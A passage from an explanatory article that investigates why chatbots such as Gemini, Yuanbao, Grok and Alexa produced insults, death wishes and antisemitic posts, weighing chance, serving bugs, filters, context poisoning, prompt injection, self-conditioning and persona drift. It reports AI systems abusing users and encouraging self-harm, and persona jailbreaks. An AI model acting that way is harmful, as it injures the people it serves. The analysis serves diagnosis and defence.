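Chance also has to account for the two insults within two hours that The Star reported. Suppose that every reply carries an independent risk of one in ten million and that a session has 50 replies. There are $50 \times 49/2 = 1{,}225$ pairs of replies, so the probability of two outbursts in the session is about

$$1{,}225 \times (10^{-7})^2 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{-11},$$

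or 1.2 in 100 billion. Over 50 million such sessions, which might be a day's use of a very large chatbot, we would expect about 0.0006 cases.

Over a year of such days, that adds up to about 0.2 cases, which is low but not absurd. Comparing double outbursts with single ones is more telling. The same 50 million sessions would include about 250 with a single outburst, and only about one affected session in 400,000 would have a second. Yet one of the three cases that Google and Tencent have confirmed was a double. People may be more likely to post a session with two insults, but hardly 100,000 times more likely. The conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumed rate. Even at one hostile reply in 10,000, only about one affected session in 400 would have another.

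Independent draws at a constant risk therefore explain Yuanbao's January case very poorly. But if an insult left in the context gave a 10% chance of another before the session ended, about 25 of the 250 affected sessions would have two. The first insult could then be due to chance, and the second to the first still being in the context.

Tencent could help settle this by disclosing whether both insults came in the same conversation. If Jianghan had started a new one, and no stored memory carried the first insult over, the cause was probably something both conversations shared, such as his code, his account settings or the servers that handled his requests.

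### Faults in the software that runs the model

Tencent attributed the abusive language to a low-probability error in the content generation process, according to TechNode's *Tencent probes abusive language incident involving Yuanbao AI assistant* (2026). This could mean an unlucky random sample or a bug in the software that serves the model to users. Two companies have described such bugs in some detail.

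On 20 February 2024 ChatGPT began to produce gibberish. VentureBeat's *ChatGPT goes off the rails with gibberish answers* (2024) described replies that mixed Spanish and English unintelligibly, made up words or repeated phrases over and over. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traced the fault to the step that picks the numbers standing for tokens. Low-level programs gave wrong results on certain arrangements of graphics processors, so the model produced slightly wrong tokens.

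Anthropic had three overlapping bugs in August and September 2025:

- A routing error sent some requests to servers set up for much longer contexts. It affected about 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4, at first and 16% in the worst hour.
- A wrong setting on some servers gave high probability to tokens that should rarely appear. Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English replies, and errors turned up in code.
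- A compiler bug disturbed the step that shortlists the most probable tokens, and sometimes the most probable token disappeared from the list.

Neither company mentioned abuse in its account. A fault that substitutes wrong tokens more or less at random produces wrong words, wrong alphabets and broken code, whereas an insult needs dozens of well-chosen tokens in order. The Gemini message was fluent, so it doesn't look like the result of such a fault. Stray errors also don't necessarily change the rest of a reply. Anthropic said that its tests had missed the problem partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

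The compiler bug is harder to dismiss, because losing the most likely token doesn't have to produce nonsense. Suppose a polite token has a probability of 0.998 and a hostile one 0.002. If the software loses the polite token, the model has only the hostile one to pick, and it continues fluently from there. A fault like this, rather than bad luck, could start the hostile reply in the branching example. Nobody has reported such a case, and Anthropic's users complained of poor quality, not insults. A lost token would also lead to an odd second choice more often than to abuse.

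There is experimental evidence that a serving shortcut can change a model's behaviour without garbling its text. Some large models consist partly of many small networks called experts, of which only a few work on any one token, and an operator can save computation by using even fewer. *SafeStart* (2026) tested how this affects safety. On Qwen1.5, dropping experts turned 101 replies harmful, and 92 of these already differed from the normal reply at the first token. The shortcut had shifted the model's activations along the refusal direction, toward the side for harmless prompts. Undoing this shift removed 97% of the first-token change. A degraded model can therefore stop refusing some harmful requests while still writing grammatically, but failing to refuse a harmful request is very different from attacking a student.

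Anthropic's routing error was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too. A fault of that kind could explain two insults to one user within two hours. It would also fit the unverified claim that Gemini's bad replies stopped after a short wait or a change of account. But Anthropic's error reached about 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's coding tool, at least once. If a fault on a shared server had caused the abuse, there should have been a burst of complaints from unrelated users in the same few hours. No such burst became public for Gemini, and reports conflict on how many Yuanbao users were affected. Tencent could check its logs to see whether insults clustered on particular machines.

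A bug could also deliver fluent abuse by sending one user a reply generated for another. Yuanbao's insults don't fit this explanation, because they were about the debugging Jianghan had asked for. The Gemini message had nothing to do with the homework, so its content can't rule out a mix-up. But Gemini would then have been generating that message for another user at the same moment, and its hostility would still need an explanation.

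### Rounding errors

Replies can also vary because of how the hardware does arithmetic, which isn't a bug. Even with greedy decoding, which involves no random draw, the same model and the same context often give different replies. Computers round after every addition, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in a 16-bit number format that many models use, where adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in two different orders produces two different sums.

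The order changes with the hardware and with the number of requests a server processes together. Thinking Machines Lab argued in September 2025 that this varying load is the main reason chatbot services give different answers to the same input (quoted in Willison, 2025). Chugh's *Batch-Invariant Kernels* describes the company's test, in which 1,000 runs at temperature zero produced 80 different replies. The replies first diverged at a choice between two harmless wordings.

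Such divergences start where two tokens are almost tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model on one set-up gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another set-up, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. Small flips like this can have large effects later in the answer. One model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems varied by up to 9% across 12 hardware and batch settings, and the length of its answers varied by up to 9,000 tokens.

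Rounding is still unlikely to be the cause of an outburst. It can decide between two tokens with nearly equal probabilities, but it can't make a token with a probability of 0.002 the most likely one. If a hostile opening were almost tied with a polite one, we would need to explain why the two were so close. When the software samples at random, a tiny shift in the probabilities changes which reply a particular user gets but barely changes how often hostile replies occur.

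Experiments on refusals offer weak support for the same conclusion. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) reports no overall effect of changing which requests share a batch. The test could detect a shift of 4.7 percentage points, which is far too coarse to detect a one-in-a-million event. A few individual replies did flip, more often toward unsafe answers, but these candidate flips disappeared when the researchers used software whose results don't depend on batch size.

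*The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that when models were given the same harmful prompt repeatedly, they switched between refusing and complying at an average rate of 19.4% at a temperature of 1.0 and 7.8% at zero. Random draws can't explain the switches at zero, so rounding or an inconsistent judge probably caused them. The paper recommends at least three samples per prompt for reliable benchmarks. That may be enough for borderline requests, but three samples would catch a reply that occurs once in 10,000 runs only about 0.03% of the time.

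Rounding matters more to an investigator, because a replay on different hardware may fail to reproduce a reply that really occurred. Differences that look like rounding can also have other causes. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found that one Llama model's standard template silently added the current date to the system prompt. When test runs spanned midnight, prompts that were meant to be identical contained different dates. This alone made outputs differ between processors on up to 37.6% of prompts whose outputs would otherwise have matched.

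### Why a filter may let the message through

A filter could still have stopped the hostile text, whatever produced it. An output filter is usually a second model, often a smaller one, that scores each reply for harm. If the score passes a threshold, the software blocks or replaces the reply. A lower threshold stops more hostile replies but also blocks more harmless ones. Suppose ten replies in a billion are hostile and the filter wrongly blocks one harmless reply in 10,000. It would then block about 100,000 harmless replies to stop ten hostile ones. An operator who finds this unacceptable will raise the threshold, and milder insults, such as telling a user to get lost, will pass.

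A filter also catches only what its makers designed it to look for. The StrongREJECT judge that Angell and colleagues used shows the problem, though it isn't a commercial filter. Its instructions are to read a reply as a malicious user would and grade how much it helps with the request. A message telling a student to die doesn't help with a true-or-false question, so it should get the lowest score. A check for garbled text would also miss the message. Another judge in the same study scores coherence, and under its instructions even a "deliberately mean" reply can earn full marks. After its 2025 bugs, Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters, which would catch Thai letters in an English answer but not an insult in good English.

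Hostile replies can be harder to filter in some settings. Reddy's conversation was about the abuse of old people, and a filter for a homework tool has to let words like "hitting" and "neglect" through. This gives operators a reason to be lenient with such topics, though it is a weak excuse for missing a death wish addressed to the reader. Many chatbots also display a reply while the model is still writing it, so a filter that waits for the full text acts too late, and one that checks only the first few words may find nothing wrong. A text filter may also miss words drawn inside a picture, which is where Yuanbao's February insult appeared.

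Researchers have also tried using the model itself as the check. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that when the software inserts into a reply the tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn, the model's activations at those tokens clearly distinguish harmful text from harmless text, and more clearly further into the reply. This kind of check could stop a tirade partway through, even if the opening had looked harmless.

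Filters also make hostile replies look rarer than they are, because users see only the ones a filter misses. If a filter caught 99% of them, one visible outburst per ten million replies would mean the model produced one per 100,000. The random token choices that turn a reply hostile would then be 100 times as likely as the public record suggests.

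## Could something in the context be the cause?

When users report that nothing in a conversation explains an insult, they usually mean that they noticed nothing that would explain it. Some possible causes are visible to them, such as the topic, a fragment pasted by accident, odd formatting or a long run of similar requests. Others are hidden, including the system prompt, stored memories, retrieved web pages and the output of tools such as a code runner. Any of these might matter, since Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request could raise the risk of a harmful reply a thousandfold or more.

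A single space at the end of a prompt can affect a model's output. In *Trailing space deterministic, comfirmed A/B test*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user describes running what seemed to be the same prompt about 60 times on one photograph, with Gemini 3 Flash at temperature zero. Three of the 156 objects in the photograph were missing from 80% of the results, and the user traced the difference to a trailing space. Language models usually process a space as part of the word that follows it, so a space with nothing after it makes an unusual sequence of tokens. This makes the unverified claim in PPC Land that a trailing space caused Gemini's hostile replies a little more believable, although missing three objects is very different from abusing a user.

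### Two cases where the context was the cause

In late 2019 Danni Morritt, a trainee paramedic, asked Amazon's voice assistant Alexa about the cardiac cycle. The answer began normally, but then described the heartbeat as bad for the planet, because it keeps people alive to use up natural resources, and urged her to kill herself. According to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Echo goes off-script and instructs user to commit suicide*, the device cited Wikipedia and repeated the passage when she had her husband listen. No encyclopaedia would publish this, so somebody had very probably vandalised the article. The Washington Times (2019) reported that Amazon had corrected the error.

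Alexa was reading out text it had looked up rather than generating it token by token. That explains why it repeated the text exactly, which unlucky sampling would not. It also explains why the user couldn't see the cause. GearBrain's *Alexa telling a woman to kill herself* points out that a prank is easier to spot on the page than in a robotic voice. Honest sources can also lead to bad answers. Full Fact's *Amazon’s Alexa has been giving more incorrect answers attributed to fact checkers* reports Amazon's explanation that Alexa had taken some answers out of context from fact-checking sites, which may print false claims to debunk them.

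Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI traced Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 to a set of old instructions. An update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had brought them back into the bot's context, where they stayed for 16 hours. The next morning, xAI's engineers ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see which ones the behaviour depended on. They blamed three lines, which told Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

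None of these lines is an instruction to be antisemitic. xAI said the line about tone made Grok prioritize earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, over its values. The cause was therefore the combination of the instructions and the hateful posts. The instructions alone look merely brash, and hateful posts on X before the update had not made Grok behave this way.

xAI had also changed Grok's published instructions a few days earlier. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the 4 July weekend the company told the bot not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. That line is not among the three that xAI blamed. The timing fits xAI's account somewhat better, since the trouble came to a head within a day of the later update. But xAI's statement gave no figures for how often Grok misbehaved with each line removed, so outsiders can't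 judge how much the earlier change contributed.

### How retrieved text can poison a context

Context poisoning happens when text from an outside source changes a model's behaviour in a way neither the user nor the operator intended. A chatbot that searches the web copies passages from the pages it finds into its context, and the software labels them as retrieved material. The model learns in training to treat this material as information, not as orders, but this is only a learned habit and can fail.

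A passage on a web page can turn a chatbot hostile in two ways. The passage may contain instructions that the model follows, an attack known as prompt injection. Or the model may pick up the passage's wording or tone without being given any instructions, as Grok did with posts on X. If the chatbot saves part of the passage to its memory, the effect can appear in a later conversation in which nobody has opened the page.

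Material in the context can skew an assistant's answer even if nobody put it there for that purpose. In *No, Grok, No*, thezvi discusses an analysis that Grok had based on a handful of sources. Whoever controls such sources controls the answer, but thezvi adds that Grok could easily have relied on a source that happened to be partisan, without anyone manipulating it. An ordinary coding request could go wrong in a similar way. Programmers swear in their comments and insult each other on help forums, and a coding assistant may read both. Nothing public suggests that this happened to Jianghan, but Tencent's statement that he had done nothing wrong doesn't rule it out.

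According to MSPoweruser, some people suspected that a hidden malicious prompt caused the Gemini message. Such a prompt would have had to leave the first 19 replies unaffected and change only the twentieth. Someone could write a prompt that takes effect only on a cue, or add one with the last message, but either would mean that the student or someone with access to his account had staged the exchange. Google should have been able to settle this quickly by looking at the full context.

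### Competing readings of the Gemini conversation

Readers of the public transcript have mostly looked for a cause in what they could see. Three of their theories are specific enough to test.

One proposed explanation is that the conversation contained so much about the abuse of old people that Gemini produced an example of verbal abuse. A text that the student pasted into his twelfth message describes emotional abuse as insulting, humiliating or threatening, and people do call old people a "burden". But nobody had asked for an example. In the transcript on Gemini's site, the chatbot answered the multiple-choice questions about abuse by picking an option and explaining it. The last of these questions came two messages before the outburst, and Gemini answered the question in between, about kinds of attention, in three neutral sentences. The hostile message also addresses its reader as "human",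 which an abusive carer would be unlikely to do.

Experiments with other models also count against this theory. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model that has seen harmful answers on one narrow subject begins to misbehave on unrelated ones. Broad misbehaviour rose when the prompt presented harmful answers as behaviour to continue, but not when it presented them as evidence to consult. The effect also varied with the model, the content and the apparent source of the messages. Reddy's quiz options were material for Gemini to classify, and its earlier replies were all civil, so it had no abusive behaviour to continue.

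The second theory is that the model was imitating science fiction. Stories in which a machine endures tedious orders until it snaps are common, and a model trained on them might continue a tedious conversation the same way. This would explain the word "human" and the grand insults, which extend to the universe. The context also contained a hint of an AI character. The twelfth message includes sentences whose writer says it cannot personally feel emotions or have personal experiences, which the student seems to have copied from a chatbot.

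The timing doesn't fit the tedium explanation well, though. Most of the requests for rewriting came in the first eight messages, and the sixth, seventh and eighth all told Gemini to add more. If tedium were the trigger, Gemini would more likely have turned hostile in its eighth reply than in its twentieth. The quiz questions may have been tedious too, but so is nearly any long homework session, and nearly all of those end politely.

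The remaining theory is that stray text from the test page triggered the reply. "(1 point)" and "Listen" appear only in the last message, which fits the timing. One user in *Regarding viral post where gemini tells user to "please die"* argued that the text showed the student was cheating on a test, and that Gemini reacted to this. However, six earlier messages had labels such as "Question 5 options", and Gemini answered all of them. "(1 point)" is a clearer sign of a graded test, but a lecture on honesty would be a more natural response to cheating than telling the student to die.

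A simpler version leaves cheating out. The jumbled message may simply have left the model less certain what should come next, so that more unusual openings survived truncation. "Listen" on a line of its own also reads like the start of a speech, and the reply began like one. (A rare string can also act as a trigger that a model learned in training, which is a separate possibility.)

The stray text is the best of these candidates, but mostly because of its timing, which is weak evidence because almost any message contains something the earlier ones did not. If Gemini had turned hostile at the question about attention, people would now blame the student's request to answer "concisely".

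Removing parts of the conversation and running it again many times would be a much better test, because the theories predict different results:

| Part removed | If the abuse questions were the cause | If the "AI snaps" story was the cause | If the stray text was the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| All material about abuse | Hostile replies become much rarer | Little change | Little change |
| The requests to rewrite or add more | Little change | Hostile replies become rarer | Little change |
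| "Question 16 (1 point)" and "Listen" | Little change | Little change | Hostile replies become much rarer |
| Everything before the last message | Hostile replies nearly disappear | Hostile replies nearly disappear | Many hostile replies remain |

If removing any one of several parts makes hostile replies much rarer, the parts probably caused the hostility together, as the instructions and the threads did in Grok's case. If no removal makes a difference, the cause was probably not in the visible conversation. Nobody appears to have published such a test, and only Google could run it properly, because it would need the same version of Gemini and any hidden context.

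### Does one hostile reply lead to another?

A chatbot's earlier replies are also part of its context. If one is hostile, the next may be more likely to be hostile too, an effect known as self-conditioning.

In *LearnLM Becomes Toxic If Its Previous Responses Are Edited to Be Toxic*, a user of Google's AI Studio, a site where developers can try out models and edit their replies, gave a small demonstration with LearnLM, an experimental Google model for education. The user replaced LearnLM's first reply with an insult and asked what it meant, and LearnLM apologised. It apologised again after the user made it appear to have urged self-harm. The user then inserted another rude reply and responded only "Understood". LearnLM's next reply, which the user had not edited, told the user to die.

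This is one conversation with no comparison, so it can't show how often the same thing would happen. It does suggest that a single hostile reply isn't always enough to keep a model hostile, since LearnLM recovered twice. The user's last message, "Understood", also accepted the abuse, whereas the earlier ones had questioned it and so invited an apology.

Controlled experiments have measured self-conditioning for mistakes, but not for insults. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) had models look up numbers and keep a running total over many turns. To separate the effect of past mistakes from the effect of a long context, it planted a chosen share of wrong answers in the history and measured accuracy, always at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was. Larger models performed better over long contexts, but they were still affected by their own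 errors.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports, in its review of this work, that the effect disappears when a model reasons in writing before it answers. If the same holds for hostility, current chatbots that reason first should recover from a hostile reply more easily than Gemini did in 2024. That is far from certain, because arithmetic slips and insults have little in common beyond appearing in the conversation history.

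Hostile users can have a similar effect. For *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, Vittorio Tantucci and Jonathan Culpeper fed ChatGPT real human disputes turn by turn. Euronews (2026) reports that its replies grew more hostile as the exchanges went on and eventually included insults and threats. OpenAI responded that the model was GPT-4o, which is no longer available. *ShareChat* (2025) looks for the same mirroring in real conversations on several platforms. It correlates the average toxicity of the user's messages in each conversation with the average toxicity of the chatbot's replies. Because averages don't preserve the order of messages, the correlation can't show whether the user or the chatbot became toxic first.

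None of this explains the first hostile message in the Gemini case. The student was never hostile, and all 19 earlier replies were polite, so self-conditioning should have kept the conversation polite. Self-conditioning better explains what came afterwards, in the "But I don't want to" drafts, and perhaps Yuanbao's second insult in January. An investigator can test for it by deleting the first hostile reply from the history, or by hiding all of the model's earlier replies, as researchers have done with Google's Gemma models.

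### Finding the smallest edit that removes the hostility

Removing parts of a prompt by hand to find the cause soon becomes unmanageable, because even 20 parts can be combined in over a million ways. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) describes a way to automate the search. A prompt-counterfactual explanation is a smallest set of parts whose removal from the prompt stops the model from showing some behaviour. Since the same prompt can give different replies, the method compares how often the behaviour occurs with and without those parts.

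Let $f(S)$ be the share of toxic replies when the model answers prompt $S$ many times, and let $\tau$ be the highest share that the investigator will accept. A set of parts $E$ is an explanation if

$$f(S \setminus E) \le \tau \quad\text{and}\quad f(S \setminus E') > \tau \ \text{ for every smaller set } E' \subset E,$$

where $S \setminus E$ is the prompt with those parts masked. The second condition keeps out parts that make no difference. For toxicity, Goethals and colleagues drew 100 replies each time and set $\tau$ at 5 in 100. The search goes as follows:

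1. Run the original prompt 100 times and have a classifier, a separate model trained to recognise toxic text, label each reply. If no more than five are toxic, stop.
2. Replace one word with underscores, run the prompt another 100 times, and count again. Do this for every word.
3. Record each word whose masking brings the count down to five or fewer.
4. Try combinations of the remaining words, smallest first, until there are enough explanations or time runs out.

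Goethals and colleagues tried this on LLaMA 3.1 8B and the smaller OLMo 2 1B, using 1,000 sentence openings from a standard collection. Most never led to toxic text. The worst for LLaMA was an unfinished remark about a "band of merry Trump-", which led to 27 toxic continuations in 100. OLMo produced only 3 in 100 from the same words. An opening about a cute little girl and her piglet led to 26 in 100 from OLMo and 2 from LLaMA. A harmless-looking prompt can therefore carry a high risk in one model and hardly any in another, so investigators can learn little about the original model by replaying the prompt on a different one.

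These were base models continuing broken-off sentences, however, so the percentages are far higher than anyone should expect from a commercial assistant.

The method finds what the toxic replies depended on, which isn't always something a person would recognise as a reason. For the "band of merry" prompt, masking "merry" cut LLaMA's toxic replies from 27 to 0, but so did masking "a" or "of", neither of which is toxic. The underscores that replace a masked word probably break up the phrase and make the model continue with a different kind of text.

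Sampling error could also explain some of the results, though not a fall from 27 toxic replies to 0. OLMo gave 6 toxic replies in 100 to some prompts. If the true rate was 6%, a new set of 100 replies would contain five or fewer toxic ones about 44% of the time, even if masking had no effect. Explanations for such borderline prompts need many more samples. There was also only slight evidence that the words have the same effect in new prompts. Prompts built around words from the explanations led to toxic text 3.0% of the time, against 2.3% for words taken at random from the same toxic prompts. With 100 prompts of each kind, a difference that small could easily be chance.

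For a long conversation, whole messages or groups of messages can take the place of words. Suppose that Google divided a shortened version of Reddy's conversation into four parts, left the final true-or-false statements in place, and counted hostile replies. This example is hypothetical and all of its numbers are invented:

| Part masked | Hostile replies in 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| Requests to rewrite or add more | 27 |
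| Quiz questions about abuse | 13 |
| Short essay questions | 31 |
| "Question 16 (1 point)" and "Listen" | 9 |
| Abuse questions and stray text together | 1 |

Masking the abuse questions and the stray text together brings the count down to five, and masking any single part does not, so that pair is an explanation. The small changes in the other two rows are within sampling error. This result would count against the story of an AI that snaps, and would suggest that the topic made abusive language more available while the stray text triggered it. Google could then narrow the pair down, for example by masking "Listen" and leaving "(1 point)". The table requires 600 replies, which Google could easily generate.

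Masking a question without its answer would leave most of the topic in the context, because Gemini's answers repeat much of what the questions said. Underscores are also a poor replacement, because they are odd text, and odd text is one of the suspected causes. Replacing the stray lines with an ordinary sentence such as "Here is the next question" would be a fairer test.

The same search can cover hidden material. Goethals and colleagues suggest applying it to stored user data. If no edit makes a difference, they think the source is probably the underlying system rather than the prompt. xAI did much the same with Grok's instructions, removing parts of them to see what changed.

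But the search can begin only if the hostile reply recurs often enough to count. If it appeared once in a million runs of the full conversation, 100 runs would almost certainly produce none. The first 100 runs are still worth doing, because a count near 30 would give the engineers something to look for and remove.

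## Does the model slip out of its assistant character?

According to the persona explanation, an outburst occurs when the model writes as a character other than the helpful assistant. Post-training leaves the model able to voice other characters, so it may reply as one of them if something moves it away from its default. This would explain why the known outbursts were fluent.

### How the idea developed

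By 2022 some AI safety researchers were describing language models as simulators. They compared the model to the laws of physics and its characters to the objects that obey those laws. The same model can produce a kind doctor or a murderer, depending on the text it has to continue. They based this argument on how models are trained, not on experiments.

*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, an online essay from 2023, took the argument further. (Waluigi is the villainous counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's video games.) It claims that training a chatbot to be polite makes a rude version easier to bring out. Text that states a rule often goes on to describe people breaking it, and stories with a hero usually have an antagonist. Also, once a model has a detailed description of one character, specifying the opposite character takes very little extra information.

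The essay conjectures that the model can switch from a polite character to a hostile one but not back. A sincerely polite character would never be rude, so a single rude reply rules it out. Polite replies never rule out a rude character, because it could be pretending. The essay concludes that a long enough conversation will end with the hostile character.

That conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose that a model starts with 99.9% of its weight on a sincere assistant and 0.1% on a pretender, who has a 1% chance of insulting the user in each reply. After 19 polite replies the pretender's share is about

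$$0.1\% \times 0.99^{19} \approx 0.083\%.$$

Polite replies lower the chance that the character is insincere, because a sincere character is slightly more likely to produce them. However long the conversation lasts, the chance that the model ever turns hostile can't exceed the 0.1% chance of insincerity it started with. Real models only approximate this kind of updating, but the essay's own premises imply a small, limited risk.

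Its evidence was also thin. It cited conversations in which Bing's chatbot became rude and never became friendly again. Other chatbots have switched between bad and good behaviour. LearnLM apologised twice after a user planted insults in its replies, and Understanding AI quotes an observer who saw Grok, early on the day it misbehaved in July 2025, praise Hitler when baited and condemn him when asked to follow up.

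Marks and colleagues kept the idea of many characters in their 2026 persona selection model and gathered evidence for it, some of it from inside models. Researchers have found patterns in a model's activations that appear when it reads sarcastic human writing, and strengthening these patterns makes the assistant sarcastic. The assistant therefore seems to be built from the same parts as other characters.

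When researchers wrote the start of a line of reasoning for Claude Opus 4 about hiding a secret goal, the model continued by writing that its goal was to make paperclips, a stock example from writing about AI takeovers. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged that goal, so the model probably took it from such writing. This makes it more believable that Gemini was imitating fiction about an AI that snaps. But nobody started Gemini's response with suspicious words, the way the researchers did for Claude.

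An assistant's behaviour could also break down without the model switching to another character. Marks and colleagues consider that the model may be telling a story in which the assistant itself goes bad, as a decent hero might in a novel. Or the model may stop voicing any character and just continue a document. Claude Opus 4.5 did this when a user's whole message was a placeholder from a programming template, and it replied with many lines of Python code. The stray test-page text in Reddy's last message is also odd input, but a model that was continuing the web page would more likely have written the next quiz question than a speech to the reader.

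### Finding the assistant inside a model

For *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues looked for the assistant persona in the activations of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They worked as follows:

1. They drew up a list of 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and hive, with five system prompts for each. Each model answered 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 replies per role.
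2. Another model judged whether each reply played the role fully, partly or not at all, and the researchers dropped the replies that did not play it.
3. For each role they averaged the model's activations over all the tokens of the remaining replies. A model processes text in a series of layers, and they used a layer in the middle. The result is a "role vector".
4. They computed the same average for replies in which the model answered as its usual self.

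They then applied principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions along which a set of points varies most. The main direction was nearly the same in all three models. Characters such as bards, ghosts and leviathans were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other. The default assistant was about 3% of the range from the evaluators' end. It was not at a similar extreme on the other main directions.

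This suggested a simpler definition. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the average activations of the default assistant and the average of the role vectors:

$$a = \bar{h}_{\text{assistant}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar{h}_r$$

Here $\bar{h}_r$ is the vector for role $r$, and the sum runs over the $R$ roles that the model played fully. Projecting a reply's activations onto this axis gives a number that is high when the model is in its usual assistant state and low when it is playing another role.

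Steering the models along the axis changed their behaviour. Lu and colleagues gave the models roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer or researcher, and steered them away from the assistant end. All three models then became more likely to speak as someone other than an AI assistant. Qwen tended to invent human identities, while Gemma tended to take on nonhuman ones. Under strong steering, Llama and Gemma produced mystical, poetic prose. Steering toward the assistant end made all three models less likely to give harmful answers to jailbreaks that assigned them a persona.

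The axis measures how far the model is from its assistant character, and hostility is only one of many ways to be far from it. A low projection alone therefore doesn't show that the model has turned hostile. The traits least like Llama's default included petty, sarcastic and flippant, but those least like Gemma's included poetic and romantic.

### Which conversations cause drift?

To see when persona drift happens, Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations in each of four areas: coding, writing, emotional support and philosophical discussion of AI. The tested models stayed in the assistant range during coding and writing, apart from slight movement, but drifted well away from it during emotional support and philosophical discussion.

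The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on what the user has just written. Bounded tasks, technical questions and requests to edit a text kept the model near the assistant end. Emotional confessions and demands that the model reflect on its own nature moved it away.

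Ordinary requests can bring a model back to its assistant character, which counts against the conjecture that the slip is one-way. In one test, a jailbreak got Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and it answered several unethical questions. After a series of how-to questions, its activations returned to the assistant range. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the runs.

Drift made harmful answers more likely but did not guarantee them. Lu and colleagues created 2,750 openings by combining the 275 roles with ten harmless questions, then followed each opening with 440 harmful requests, one at a time. The first reply's position on the axis correlated with the rate of harmful second replies at 0.39 to 0.52, accounting for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Openings near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful replies. A reply counted as harmful if it went along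 with the request, so the experiment didn't measure how often a drifting model insults people.

In the clearest case of dangerous drift, Llama endorsed a simulated user's wish to leave the world behind. Llama's projection fell gradually as the user became more attached to the model, which by the end failed to recognise an emergency.

### What activation capping achieved

Lu and colleagues then tested whether preventing the drift would prevent the harm. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum for the projection and leaves the model alone as long as it stays above it. If $h$ is the activation at some layer, $v$ the axis scaled to length one and $\tau$ the minimum, the software replaces $h$ with

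$$h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0),$$

where $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the projection. With a minimum of 5, for example, a projection of 7 stays as it is, while a projection of 3 rises to 5. Lu and colleagues set the minimum near the default assistant's typical value and applied it at several neighbouring layers, for every token.

Capping reduced harmful replies to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama. It did not lower their scores on tests of following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the best of many settings, so the figure may slightly overstate the benefit. When they replayed the Llama conversation with the same user messages and the cap in place, the model treated the suicidal remarks as signs of serious distress and suggested that the user also seek contact with other people.

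The replay is stronger evidence than the falling projection alone, because if drift had merely accompanied the harmful replies, blocking it should have made no difference.

### Do the documented outbursts fit?

The persona explanation fits Bing's "Sydney" best. Kevin Roose asked about its "shadow self", the kind of question that moved the models Lu and colleagues studied away from the assistant persona. Emotional disclosures had the same effect, and Copilot's callous reply followed one, from a user who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder. But the models that drifted in the study became too warm rather than callous. For example, Qwen's output included a promise to stay with an isolated user forever.

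The Gemini and Yuanbao cases fit this explanation poorly. Homework questions, code changes and revisions to a greeting image all resemble the requests that kept the models near the assistant end. If the latest message matters most, drift should be especially unlikely after a pair of true-or-false questions. Gemini's earlier replies also show no gradual change in tone.

The assistant character may be less stable during coding than Lu and colleagues' simulated conversations suggest. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 57 real working sessions with AI agents, most of them for programming. They copied a session at various points and asked the copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length. A model that normally denied having preferences might pick Python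 after real work.

On a 0-to-3 scale of assistant-like manner, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower in one long session than they did after filler. The drop usually appeared early and did not keep growing. A later extension of the study found a large shift in Claude Opus 5 and almost none in GPT-6.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the judge. When five judge models scored one Claude model's replies across all 57 sessions, the average shift was only about 0.04 points, and its direction varied between judges. Naming a favourite language is also very different from telling a user to get lost. Ding and colleagues give a reason to doubt that coding keeps a model's manner fixed, but no evidence that it leads to hostility.

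Language is another complication, because both Yuanbao users were Chinese and the original axis came from English text. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) extracted a separate axis from Qwen 3 32B for each of 31 languages and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Two separate English extractions scored 0.97, but the Chinese and English axes scored only 0.62. The default assistant also fell below the English minimum in all 30 other languages, so that minimum doesn't transfer to them.

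So the finding that coding keeps the model in character may not hold in Chinese. But Yoo and colleagues found no sign that the assistant is easier to push out of character in Chinese. The gap between the default assistant and the other roles was larger in Chinese than in any other language. Yuanbao also ran on Hunyuan or DeepSeek's R1, not Qwen, and could be easier or harder than Qwen to push out of character.

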